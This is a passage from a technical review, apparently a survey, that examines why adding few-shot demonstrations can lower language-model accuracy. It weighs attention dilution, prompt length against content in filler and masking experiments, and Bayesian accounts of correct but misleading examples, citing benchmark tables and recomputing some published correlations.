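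Batch size also affects accuracy in a way that the question's share of attention can't explain. With 80 demonstrations of grade-school mathematics, accuracy was 11.0 percent with a single batch, 12.3 with batches of 8 and 10.5 with batches of 2. Batches of 2 leave the most attention for the question but gave the lowest accuracy. The differences are small, but Yuan and colleagues' explanation is plausible: information can't pass between demonstrations in tiny batches, and Bakalova and colleagues found that this exchange is important on ambiguous tasks.

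### A cleaner intervention

Ahmed, Wenbo and Liu (2025), in *MateICL*, adopt the same diagnosis but make a smaller change. They build on parallel context windows, an earlier method in which the model processes several full windows of demonstrations separately and the test question attends to all of them. MateICL multiplies the attention weights on the question by a number that grows with the number of windows, then rescales all the weights. With nine windows the number is 5, which is equivalent to adding $\ln 5$, or about 1.6, to the question's attention scores.

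These are the averages for the original LLaMA-7B on seven classification tasks, in percent:

| Windows | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel windows | 79.7 | 80.7 | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| With MateICL | – | 82.1 | 83.3 | 83.0 |

On TREC, where the task is to classify questions by type, accuracy with nine windows was 41.2 percent without the multiplier and 90.7 percent with it. Both versions use the same windows and position numbers, so the change in attention must cause the difference. This is the best evidence that a many-shot prompt can leave too little attention on the test question, and that restoring this attention restores accuracy.

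It is less clear that the same thing happens in an ordinary prompt. Parallel windows reuse the same position numbers, so nine windows put nine tokens at each position, all apparently equally close to the question. Each window also has its own first token, and first tokens tend to attract a lot of attention. The question therefore probably loses more attention than it would if the demonstrations followed one another normally.

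The benefit is also much smaller in newer models. With windows of 4,096 tokens, Ahmed and colleagues found that the multiplier raised LongChat's average on the classification tasks from 78.8 to 86.8 percent, but raised Llama 3 8B's only from 84.9 to 86.3 and Qwen2-7B's from 86.0 to 86.3. Better training on long prompts may have already solved most of the problem by 2024. Alternatively, these tasks may have a ceiling of around 86 percent, since all three models end up there. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Ahmed and colleagues tested a model from 2025 or later.

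### Why a smaller average share may not matter

Suppose a layer has 32 heads, and only two of them supply the content of the test question. These two give it 90 percent of their attention at every shot count, while the other 30 go from 50 percent to 4. The average share falls from 53 to 9 percent, but the heads that matter haven't changed at all. (The average could equally well hide a drop in just those two.)

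Real heads do differ this much. *AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effective number of tokens each head attends to, $1/\sum_i \alpha_i^2$, in Llama 3 8B on ordinary web text. One head in the first layer attended to a few hundred tokens, and the number grew roughly in proportion to the length of the text. A head in layer 29 stayed at one or two tokens throughout. Wang and colleagues argue that heads that collect information from the whole text should spread out as it grows, while heads that look up one item should stay sharp. In a few-shot prompt, a head that builds the function vector is working correctly when it gives most of its attention to demonstrations, so a high $\lambda$ is a problem only in a head that should be reading the question.

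Scores can also rise as examples accumulate, because above the first layer both queries and keys depend on the rest of the prompt. In Wessel's experiments, the top retrieval head became more influential with more examples, although dilution alone would have weakened it. $o_T$ is the true zero-shot output only in the first layer, because in higher layers the question's tokens have already taken in information from the examples.

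However, according to *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026), attention averages over ever more tokens if it sharpens too slowly as the context gets longer, and collapses onto the single nearest token if it sharpens too fast. *SSA* (2025) attributes some failures of in-context learning on unusually large inputs to this kind of collapse rather than to dilution. Raising the question's scores far enough would make the head ignore the demonstrations.

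Attention sinks are tokens with little content, usually the first in the prompt, that receive the attention a head doesn't need elsewhere. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) treats them as an added problem, since a sink that always takes half of the attention leaves only the other half for a growing number of useful tokens. But if the sink's score is fixed, rather than its share, the sink can reduce how much attention the test question loses as demonstrations are added. Suppose the invented example also has a sink with an exponentiated score of 50. The question's share is then $2/54$, or 3.7 percent, at 4 shots and $2/102$, or 2.0 percent, at 100. It falls by about half, compared with a thirteenfold drop without the sink. Most of the attention the demonstrations gain comes from the sink, whose share falls from 93 to 49 percent. Because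 the denominator grows proportionally less with the sink, the head behaves more like the linear version, where the two contributions add.

Accuracy does not reliably rise or fall with the share of attention either. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) studied 12 models and found that attention to demonstrations did not predict how much a model benefits from them. In the hidden-grid experiments by Matsutani and colleagues, each demonstration is about as long as the test problem, so the test problem makes up only about 3 percent of a 32-shot prompt, yet accuracy was still well above its zero-shot level. Dilution may still have lowered accuracy, but the examples raised it by more.

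### Which declines could this explain?

With fixed scores, $\lambda$ can only rise as demonstrations accumulate. The damage should therefore be small at first and grow steadily, which fits a slow decline past the peak. This pattern doesn't fit the U-shaped curve of Llama 3.3 70B on news articles, or the result in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) that padding the prompt helped before it hurt.

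Dilution by the number of examples can't alone explain the gap between the two longest Banking77 prompts, because both had the same number. Examples similar to the test message might still get higher scores than random ones and take more of the attention. But $\lambda$ would then depend on which examples the prompt contains, and the similar examples might instead do harm through the labels they promote. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* measures shifts of attention between demonstrations, and these can also change the answer while $\lambda$ stays the same.

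Qwen3-8B's decline on number theory is a better candidate for this explanation, because the model has to keep attending to the problem as it writes its solution. When the prompt grows from 32 to 128 demonstrations of similar length, the question's attention scores would have to rise by $\ln 4$, or about 1.4, for it to keep its share of attention. A researcher could add 1.4 to the scores of the question's tokens in the 128-shot prompt and change nothing else. If accuracy returned to its 32-shot level, and subtracting 1.4 in the 32-shot prompt caused the same errors as the longer prompt, lost attention would be a convincing explanation. If accuracy stayed low, the cause would have to be something other than the question's share of attention.

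## The explanation from prompt length, and the test that separates length from content

Every added demonstration makes the prompt longer, and the extra length may reduce accuracy regardless of what the text contains. The model might pay less attention to the test question. A longer prompt also moves its tokens further apart, and it may change how long the model reasons before it answers. If length is the cause, uninformative text of the same length should reduce accuracy as much as the demonstrations do.

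### Three worked solutions on MATH500

One of the larger losses from only a few examples appears in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, where three small models solved competition problems from MATH500. In one condition the prompt also contained three correct worked solutions, drawn at random from a pool that the researchers had generated beforehand. These are average accuracies over five runs on 200 test problems, in percent:

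| Model | No demonstrations | Three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.2 | 79.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 67.7 | 77.9 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 87.5 | 68.1 |

Gemma's gain probably has little to do with mathematics. Gemma often failed to put its final answer in the box the prompt asked for, and the scoring program counted those answers as wrong. When a second model extracted the answers, Gemma's accuracy without demonstrations rose to about 91 percent. The three demonstrations may mainly have shown Gemma the format. The paper gives no three-demonstration score with the better extraction, so it's possible that they even made Gemma's mathematics worse.

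Ministral's loss is harder to explain away, and it grew with longer demonstrations. The researchers also retrieved solutions to problems similar to the test problem, taking only training problems that the model sometimes failed. Those solutions are much longer:

| Demonstrations | Average prompt length (tokens) | Accuracy | Answers that match a demonstration's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 random | 3,859 | 68.1 | 15.1 |
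| 1 retrieved | 3,807 | 68.5 | 14.9 |
| 3 retrieved | 11,112 | 26.5 | 64.3 |

One long demonstration did as much harm as three short ones with the same total length, which favors length over the number of examples as the explanation. But the last column shows that Ministral often solved one of the demonstration problems instead of the test problem. With three retrieved solutions, 73.5 percent of its answers were wrong and 64.3 percent matched a demonstration's answer, which is seven out of every eight errors. Length may make this mistake more likely, but blank filler couldn't cause it because it would contain no other problem to solve.

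The paper's appendix separates length from quality more carefully. The researchers paraphrased MATH500 problems to produce 318 pairs that share a solution method, and used each paraphrase as a "gold" demonstration for the original problem. A single gold demonstration raised accuracy well above both the zero-shot prompt and a prompt with unrelated demonstrations. They then lengthened the prompt, either by repeating the gold demonstration or by adding unrelated ones. Accuracy rose further at first with both methods, but as the prompt kept growing, accuracy fell below that of all three original prompts, including the one with no demonstrations.

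Accuracy fell below the baseline when the prompt repeated a worked solution twenty times, but this doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that length alone is enough to cause the drop. Each repetition also gives the model another chance to copy from the wrong problem, and copying the final answer would always be an error because the researchers had removed pairs with identical answers. They report how often Ministral answered the wrong problem in the retrieval experiment, but not in this one. The result does rule out poor examples as the only cause, since repeating a good example doesn't make it worse.

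### Essays, blank spaces and masked tokens

Other researchers have used filler that contains no problems. An early study, *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024), padded the same reasoning questions with different kinds of text in different places. Accuracy dropped at lengths far below the models' limits. Next-word prediction performance also correlated negatively with accuracy on the task, a pattern similar to that of Gemini 1.5 Pro on MATH, where loss improved while accuracy fell.

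The best-known version of the length claim comes from Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split each problem into evidence (such as the facts of a word problem) and a question, then inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. The tasks were grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), programming (HumanEval) and adding up three variables from a list of 50. To check that the model could still find the evidence, they separately asked it to recite the evidence and the question word for word.

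With essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy on the same problems was about 24 points lower. When Du and colleagues replaced the essays with whitespace, the losses were generally smaller but remained, and Llama lost 48 points on the sums. In one example, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 equals x2 + 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model writes that x2 equals 100, then three steps later writes that it can't find x3 because it doesn't have the value of x2.

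Their last control removes the filler from the computation. A mask keeps every other token from attending to it, but the tokens after it keep the position numbers they would have had. Competition for attention therefore can't be the cause of any remaining loss. The table shows accuracy without filler and the change, in points, for each amount of masked filler:

| Model and task | No filler | 3,750 tokens | 7,500 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
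|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 97.0 | −11.0 | −35.0 | −24.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 86.1 | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.3 | −19.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | 62.8 | −11.3 | −15.9 | −15.5 | −21.1 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3 | −5.5 | −22.0 | −16.5 | −50.0 |
| Mistral 7B, sums | 66.0 | −5.0 | −11.0 | −19.0 | −34.0 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 64.5 | −2.1 | −4.8 | −8.2 | −15.1 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 53.8 | −4.7 | −7.5 | −11.0 | −11.8 |
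| Mistral 7B, HumanEval | 34.8 | −7.3 | −8.5 | −10.4 | −7.9 |

"Length alone" is a misleading name for the cause of these losses. Both models represent position through the distance between tokens, so masked filler placed before every visible token would change neither the distances between visible tokens nor the answer. The filler does harm here because it leaves a gap of up to 30,000 positions in the middle of a problem. In a many-shot prompt, the test question is in one piece directly before the answer, and only the demonstrations are far away.

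Another layout, closer to a many-shot prompt, put the whitespace first and the evidence next to the question. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. This would be good evidence for the length explanation if whitespace were harmless.

### Is filler ever neutral?

Whitespace turns out to be a poor choice. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, compared several kinds of filler at the same length. On MMLU with about 4,000 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored as follows:

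| Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1 |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5 |
| The same filler, masked | 53.9 |
| Visible whitespace | 36.0 |

Neutral text lowered performance by 1.6 points, while whitespace lowered it by 23.1. A long run of blanks is unusual input, and that alone could hurt performance, apart from any effect of length. This possibility weakens the evidence from Du and colleagues' whitespace experiments and from the experiment in which Yuan and colleagues added blank spaces after each demonstration.

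Liu's main task was retrieving a fact from a long text. The prompt included a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 96 to 99 percent of the questions correctly. When a mask hid the same filler, accuracy fell to 48 to 54 percent. Liu therefore argues that masking measures the effect of an unfamiliar gap in positions rather than the effect of length.

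That argument is convincing for retrieval but less so for reasoning. Liu reproduced the masking loss on 1,000 MMLU questions with two other models, but tested visible neutral text in that experiment only up to about 4,000 tokens. At 30,000 tokens, the visible essays used by Du and colleagues lowered Llama's MMLU score by about 24 points, slightly more than the masked filler did. The two losses may have different causes, and essays are not perfectly neutral. Still, ordinary text at that length lowered a capable model's accuracy on questions it could recite.

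Larger commercial models, except Claude, lost much less. With 30,000 whitespace tokens, GPT-4o lost 1 point on MMLU and 7 on GSM8K, while Gemini 2.0 gained about 6 points on GSM8K. Claude fell from 82.2 to 14.6 percent on MMLU. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so Claude probably often failed to choose an option. The published figures for Claude are also identical for two different tasks, so at least one row is probably wrong. These models date from 2024 and early 2025.

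*Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that newer models still lose some accuracy on olympiad mathematics when the prompt contains long additional input or the problem is part of a larger task. The losses were 12 percent for Qwen3.5-27B, 15 percent for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and 9 percent each for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. All of the models also produced shorter reasoning for the same problems, by up to 74 percent on average. Longer prompts could therefore lower accuracy by shortening the reasoning, even when the model finds the information it needs. This could contribute to Qwen3-8B's decline on number theory, and an easy first check would be whether its solutions get shorter between 32 and 128 demonstrations.

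The strongest form of the length explanation, that lengthening a prompt always lowers accuracy, is false. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) wrote each prompt twice. When the models answered without reasoning first, this significantly raised accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark and significantly lowered it in none. Padding the prompts with periods to the same length did not improve accuracy, so the repeated content must have helped. Most of these prompts were short, so the results don't show what happens at 30,000 tokens.

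Adding even one short sentence to a prompt can also do harm. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how the logit of "Berlin" changed when single sentences were put in front of "The capital of Germany is". "Computers are useful" lowered it by 1.1. "The capital of France is Paris", a one-shot demonstration of about the same length, raised it by 1.8. A few tokens can't create a long gap or a crowded context, so these changes must come from the sentences' content.

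### Splitting a loss of accuracy into two parts

A length-matched control is a prompt as long as the few-shot prompt but without its informative content. If $A_c(k)$ is accuracy with filler as long as $k$ demonstrations, the loss below zero-shot splits into

$$A(0) - A(k) = \big[A(0) - A_c(k)\big] + \big[A_c(k) - A(k)\big]$$

The first bracket is the accuracy lost to length, and the second is the accuracy lost to content. Suppose accuracy is 80 percent with no examples, 74 percent with filler and 70 percent with demonstrations. Length then lowers accuracy by 6 points, and content lowers it by another 4. If accuracy with demonstrations were 78 percent instead, length would still lower it by 6 points, but content would raise it by 4.

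To test whether length explains a decline past the peak, a researcher has to start with the best number of demonstrations, $k^*$, and add filler until the prompt is as long as one with a larger number, $k$. If accuracy falls as far as it does with the real extra demonstrations, the content of those demonstrations isn't needed to explain the decline. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* comes close to this design by padding the gold demonstration, but its padding consists of other demonstrations rather than filler.

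*Back to the Question* (2026) applies the first kind of control to models that answer questions about images. Adding irrelevant images lowered accuracy. Replacing them with solid black images of the same size, which keeps the number and positions of the image tokens the same, removed much of the loss. Averaged over benchmarks, content accounted for 69 to 81 percent of the loss in the three models, and length for the remaining 19 to 31 percent. The split varied by benchmark, and the share for length may be too high because a prompt full of black images is itself unusual.

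Adding demonstrations usually also lengthens the prompt, which makes the effects of number and length hard to separate. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, separated them on a different kind of task. They gave 16 models up to 2,000 items, such as film reviews, and asked for a total, such as how many were positive. Every model could handle the items individually, but fewer than 20 percent of the totals were right at 2,000 items. The number of items affected success more than the length of the prompt did. With Ministral, by contrast, one long demonstration and three short ones gave equal accuracy. This difference makes sense because a model has to process every review to count the positive ones but doesn't have to solve every demonstration.

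### Length and content in the residual stream

Ovcharov applied a length-matched control to the model's activations to test what the paper calls the distortion hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, demonstrations push the model's internal representation away from the right answer, and a larger push does more harm.

Eleven of the 12 models were transformers, and the other was a state-space model, which works without attention. They classified 204 Ukrainian news texts by topic and 196 Ukrainian court decisions by outcome. Two models produced too many invalid answers to score. Demonstrations raised the other ten models' scores by an average of 24 points on the news task but only 3.4 on the legal task, where Ovcharov had to shorten each demonstration to 300 characters.

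To measure the push, Ovcharov recorded the hidden state $h$ at the position where the model gives its answer, once without demonstrations (ZS) and once with them (FS). The shift is the cosine distance between the two:

$$\mathrm{shift}_{FS} = 1 - \cos(h_{ZS}, h_{FS})$$

It is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. But the few-shot prompts were five to eight times as long as the zero-shot ones, and length could move the vector too. For the control, random tokens replaced the demonstrations, with the same length and prompt structure. The content delta is what remains after subtracting the shift that random text causes:

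$$\Delta_{\mathrm{cnt}} = \mathrm{shift}_{FS} - \mathrm{shift}_{\mathrm{rand}}$$

These are the values for the ten models with valid answers on the news task. The last column is the shift from random text divided by the total shift.

| Model | Change in accuracy (points) | Total shift | Shift from random text | Content delta | Share from random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 8B | +23.5 | 0.610 | 0.087 | 0.523 | 14% |
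| Mistral 7B | +47.5 | 0.451 | 0.205 | 0.246 | 45% |
| Falcon3 7B | +29.4 | 0.327 | 0.103 | 0.224 | 31% |
| Qwen3 8B | +37.3 | 0.325 | 0.106 | 0.219 | 33% |
| Nemotron 8B | +26.0 | 0.277 | 0.064 | 0.213 | 23% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | +26.0 | 0.219 | 0.047 | 0.172 | 21% |
| Qwen3 14B | +35.0 | 0.201 | 0.033 | 0.168 | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | +14.7 | 0.157 | 0.017 | 0.139 | 11% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +2.5 | 0.109 | 0.014 | 0.096 | 13% |
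| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.5 | 0.319 | 0.252 | 0.067 | 79% |

The paper's key case is Llama 3.3 70B, the only one of these models that lost accuracy on the news task. Its total shift of 0.319 is above average, as the distortion hypothesis would predict. But random text alone produces a shift of 0.252, which leaves only 0.067 attributable to the content of the demonstrations. Ovcharov concludes that the model looks distorted but is mostly responding to a longer prompt.

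This is less typical than the paper suggests. Its abstract attributes 40 to 79 percent of the shift to length, but the share ranges from 11 to 79 percent across all 12 models and exceeds 40 percent in only three. In most of the models, the shift came mainly from something other than length.

### Do larger shifts do more harm?

The distortion hypothesis predicts a negative correlation between shift and benefit. Ovcharov reports that benefit correlates at 0.20 with the total shift and 0.65 with the content delta, and interprets this as the reverse of the prediction, with models gaining more when the demonstrations' content changes their representations more. The share of attention that goes to the demonstrations has a correlation of only 0.02 with benefit.

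The contrast between 0.20 and 0.65 is partly an artifact, because the paper compares two kinds of correlation. The first appears to be a Pearson correlation, which uses the values themselves, and the second is a Spearman correlation, which uses only their ranks. Calculating both from the table gives a smaller difference:

| | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Total shift and benefit | 0.37 | 0.42 |
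| Content delta and benefit | 0.42 | 0.65 |

The remaining difference in the Spearman column comes entirely from Llama 3.3 70B. Subtracting the control moves Llama from fifth place to last, but the other nine models have the same order whether ranked by total shift or by content delta. Without Llama, both correlations are 0.51.

The paper's robustness check doesn't match its data either. Ovcharov reports that leaving out Granite weakens the correlation for content delta from 0.65 to 0.50. But Granite has by far the largest content delta and only the seventh-largest gain, so leaving it out strengthens the correlation in the paper's data to 0.86.

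The results still count against the distortion hypothesis, since even the total shift correlates positively with benefit. But the evidence that the random-text control reveals a relationship depends on one model out of ten. On the legal task, the correlation for content delta was 0.59, which is not statistically significant.

A comparison across models is also a weak test of what happens inside one model as examples accumulate. Mistral 7B could have a larger shift than Gemma because the two networks scale their activations differently. To test whether distortion causes a decline past the peak, a researcher would measure the shift in the same model at several shot counts. Ovcharov used one few-shot prompt per model and task, and does not state how many demonstrations it contained or which layer the hidden states came from.

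### What the subtraction leaves out

Cosine distance measures how far a vector has turned from the zero-shot direction, but not which way, so subtracting one distance from another does not separate the effect of length from the effect of content. If the averages for Llama 3.3 70B came from one prompt, the shifts of 0.319 and 0.252 would be angles of about 47 and 42 degrees, and the content delta would be the difference between the shifts, 0.067. With that delta, the two vectors could be only 5 or 6 degrees apart, if they turned the same way, or 89 degrees apart, if they turned in opposite directions. The content of the demonstrations would have changed the vector very little in the first case and a great deal in the second.

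Ovcharov could have measured the distance between the few-shot and random-text vectors directly. For Llama, that distance could be anywhere from about 0.005 to 0.98. Even if we knew it, we wouldn't know whether the vector had moved toward the right answer. To find out, we would need to project the change onto the difference between the answers' unembedding vectors.

Besides its content, random text differs from demonstrations in its token frequencies and lack of grammar, as Ovcharov acknowledges, so a model may react strongly to it because it is strange. The large gap between whitespace and neutral text in Liu's experiment makes this a serious worry. Some of Llama's 0.252 could be a reaction to gibberish, which would make the real effect of length smaller. Ovcharov suggests shuffled demonstrations and demonstrations with wrong labels as further controls. Coherent text on another subject would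 be useful too.

More importantly, Ovcharov did not report accuracy with random text in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't give a value for $A_c(k)$ in the equation above or show how much of Llama's loss of accuracy comes from length.

### Blocking attention to the demonstrations

Ovcharov tested causation with an ablation in Llama 3.3 70B that blocked all attention from the last token to the demonstrations, in every layer and head, but left the position numbers unchanged. Accuracy rose from 55.9 to 59.3 percent, slightly above the 58.3 percent without demonstrations. Ovcharov concludes that the demonstrations' content lowers this model's accuracy while their length raises it.

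The model got 119 of 204 news texts right with no demonstrations, 114 with them, and 121 with them blocked. The five-text loss from adding demonstrations is not statistically significant, and the supposed benefit of length is two texts. Ovcharov ran a compressed 4-bit version of the model and notes that the compression itself could have caused the harm.

Blocking the last token's attention to the demonstrations doesn't remove their content either, because the test question's tokens can still attend to the demonstrations and the last token can still attend to the question. In five models, Kukreja and colleagues found that this indirect influence can be much larger than the direct one. Restoring the middle-layer heads' outputs at the last position to their values without an irrelevant prefix recovered 41 to 90 percent of the lost logit. Blocking the same heads from attending to the prefix at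 that position raised the logit by at most 0.17.

The mask has a second effect as well. Suppose a head gives a share $a$ of its attention to the demonstrations, and its output is $P + U$, with $P$ from the demonstrations and $U$ from everything else. Since the remaining weights must still sum to one, blocking the demonstrations changes the output by

$$-P + \frac{a}{1-a}\,U$$

as Kukreja and colleagues show. With $a = 0.8$, everything outside the demonstrations counts five times as much as before. So if accuracy recovers, the reason could be that harmful content is gone or that the test question has regained its attention. A researcher could tell these apart by removing $P$ without rescaling $U$, and then by rescaling $U$ without removing $P$. Kukreja and colleagues did this for the heads they had linked to irrelevant prefixes, and found that removing $P$ accounted for most of the drop in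 support for irrelevant words, while rescaling $U$ increased the heads' direct support for the right answer.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

If Ovcharov is right about Llama 3.3 70B, length helps and content harms, whereas the padding experiments found that length harms. But two additional correct answers can't establish that length helps. The experiments may also have used very different amounts of text, since the smallest gap that Du and colleagues tested was 3,750 tokens and the sentences in the news task are short. In the gold-demonstration experiment, a modest amount of padding raised accuracy before more padding lowered it, so both effects could occur in the same model at different lengths.

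Two of Ovcharov's claims are also in tension. Ovcharov interprets Llama's small content delta as evidence that the model barely processes what the demonstrations contain, but interprets the masking result as evidence that this content harms its performance. Both could be true if a small change in the wrong direction is enough to switch the answer, but then the size of the content delta is a poor measure of how much the content matters.

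The length explanation is most plausible for prompts of many thousands of tokens and tasks that need several steps, such as Qwen3-8B's number theory problems with 128 worked solutions. It can't explain the gap between the two longest Banking77 prompts, which contained the same number of examples. It also doesn't fit Llama 3.3 70B's U-shaped curve on news articles, which was lowest with only two examples.

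## The explanation from correct but misleading examples

In the longest Banking77 prompts, examples similar to the test message gave much lower accuracy than random ones, although both sets had correct labels. A correct example can still mislead because it is evidence about which task the user has in mind, and several tasks may fit the same examples.

The Peru prompt pairs three countries with their capitals, but Paris, Tokyo and Cairo are also the largest cities in their countries. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives a similar example. After "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris", the answer for the USA could be Washington or New York. The examples are correct for someone who wants capitals, but the model could still follow the wrong rule and give the largest city.

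Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested which rule GPT-3 models follow in such cases. In one prompt, every example labeled 1 was a positive film review and every example labeled 0 was a negative restaurant review. The models then labeled new reviews by sentiment and mostly ignored the subject. Across several datasets, an instruction-tuned GPT-3 followed the less obvious rule, such as one based on text length, on only 30.5 percent of the test items where the two rules disagreed. When the examples did distinguish the rules, the figure rose only to 51.6 percent, so clear evidence in the prompt doesn't always overcome the model's initial preference.

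### Demonstrations as evidence

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposed that a pretrained model implicitly infers a hidden concept from the prompt. In the Bayesian account that grew out of this idea, the model's prediction for a test question $x$ after demonstrations $D = (d_1,\dots,d_k)$ is an average over possible tasks $h$:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_h p(y \mid x, h)\,p(h \mid D), \qquad p(h \mid D) \propto p(h)\prod_{i=1}^{k} p(d_i \mid h)$$

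Here $p(h)$ is how probable task $h$ was before any demonstrations, and $p(d_i \mid h)$ is how probable demonstration $i$ would be if $h$ were the task. Each demonstration multiplies the odds between two tasks by the ratio of its probabilities under those tasks.

If both rules give "Paris" for France, the output doesn't favor either of them, but the input might. Suppose that countries like France, Japan and Egypt appear 1.5 times as often in lists of largest cities as in lists of capitals. Every such demonstration then multiplies the odds of "largest city" by 1.5. These are the probabilities if the two rules start out equal:

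| Demonstrations | Capital (intended) | Largest city |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 31% | 69% |
| 4 | 16% | 84% |
| 8 | 4% | 96% |

For Turkey, where the rules disagree, the probability of Ankara, the intended answer, falls from 50 to 4 percent. The model becomes increasingly confident in Istanbul, even though every demonstration gave a correct capital.

In this example accuracy falls from the start, but with a small change it rises first and then falls. Suppose that, before any demonstrations, "capital" has a probability of 9 percent, "largest city" 1 percent, and unrelated tasks such as naming the currency 90 percent. Suppose also that each demonstration is 100 times less probable under the unrelated tasks than under "capital". The probability of "capital" is then 9 percent with no examples, 80 percent with two, 64 percent with four, 26 percent with eight and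 1 percent with sixteen. It rises at first because the early examples eliminate the unrelated tasks, then falls as later ones slowly raise the probability of the wrong rule, "largest city".

But this can't happen on average if the demonstrations are a random sample from the intended task $h^*$ and the model's probabilities are accurate. For any other task $h$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{d \sim h^*}\!\left[\log \frac{p(d \mid h^*)}{p(d \mid h)}\right] \ge 0$$

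so a typical new example supports the right task or leaves the odds alone. For the wrong rule to keep gaining, either the examples must be unrepresentative or the model must misjudge how probable they are. This fits the pattern in classification, where accuracy mostly levels off with random examples and the large Banking77 decline came from selected ones.

Real models also seem to give each further example less weight. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 demonstrations of a persona, such as a narcissist's answers to yes-or-no questions. They modeled the log-odds of the persona after $N$ demonstrations as

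$$\log o = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is the starting log-odds, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly later examples lose force. With an additional term for steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with held-out averages of the model's behavior. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, it would take 64 demonstrations to move the odds as far as eight do in the capitals table. Misleading evidence could therefore take dozens of examples to show its effect.

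A good fit doesn't prove that the model performs Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information. If the model generates extra data points before making a prediction, the prediction should stay the same on average, because those points add no new information. In some of their experiments with Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the predictions drifted, particularly over long sequences. This rules out exact Bayesian inference in those settings. The looser claim that demonstrations shift the model's weight between tasks is still compatible with these results, but it makes fewer definite predictions.

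### A few examples that retrieve the wrong task

The best-developed Bayesian theory of harm from demonstrations comes from Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*. In their model, each task is a linear function with noisy outputs, and the tasks seen in training form groups of similar functions. An ideal predictor, given $k$ demonstrations and a new input $x$, predicts

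$$\hat y = \Big\langle x,\ \sum_{m} \tilde\pi_m \tilde w_m \Big\rangle$$

where $\tilde\pi_m$ is the updated weight of group $m$ and $\tilde w_m$ is the updated center of that group.

Demonstrations change this prediction in two ways. Re-weighting raises $\tilde\pi_m$ for the groups that fit the examples, which amounts to retrieving a familiar task. Shifting moves every center toward the function in the prompt, $w^*$, which amounts to learning a new one. In one dimension, with inputs whose squares average 1, the shifted center is

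$$\tilde w_m = \frac{w_m + k\delta\,w^*}{1 + k\delta}$$

where $\delta$ measures how much functions vary within a group relative to the noise in the outputs. If $\delta = 0.01$, ten examples move the center 9 percent of the way to $w^*$, a hundred move it 50 percent and a thousand move it 91 percent. The weights can change much faster because they depend exponentially on the evidence.

Re-weighting is a problem if the examples resemble a familiar but wrong task. Lin and Lee prove that if the groups are narrow enough, and relying entirely on the most misleading one would be worse than the zero-shot prediction, then error must rise above its zero-shot level at some number of examples. They call this "early ascent". In their simulation, the wrong group gained weight up to about 32 examples, and error later fell as the groups' centers shifted.

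In one example from the paper, GPT-3.5 was given the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, followed by the same question about a banana. Instead of translating the second question, the model answered in Korean that bananas are yellow. The paper also cites GPT-3's accuracy on LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage. Accuracy was 76.2 percent with no examples, 72.5 percent with one and 86.4 percent with several. This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't establish the cause. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* attributes the same dip to the unfamiliar structure of a few-shot prompt.

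With correct labels, the theory predicts an early loss followed by recovery, because enough examples eventually determine the function. In the capitals example, however, accuracy never recovers, because no demonstration distinguishes the two rules, no matter how many the user adds. The theory also fits the two GPT-3 models that translated French worse with one example and recovered by ten. It fits Llama 3.3 70B on news articles less well, because that model recovered only part of its loss by eight examples. It doesn't explain Qwen3-8B's late decline on number theory, because it predicts a late rise in error only if the labels are wrong.

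### Edited examples with correct labels

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, tested directly whether correct examples can do harm. They edited the inputs of demonstrations while keeping the outputs correct for the task, and called these edits task-preserving perturbations. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, they changed the sentiment of sentences and updated the labels to match. For example, replacing "can" with "can't" in "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" changes the label from positive to negative.

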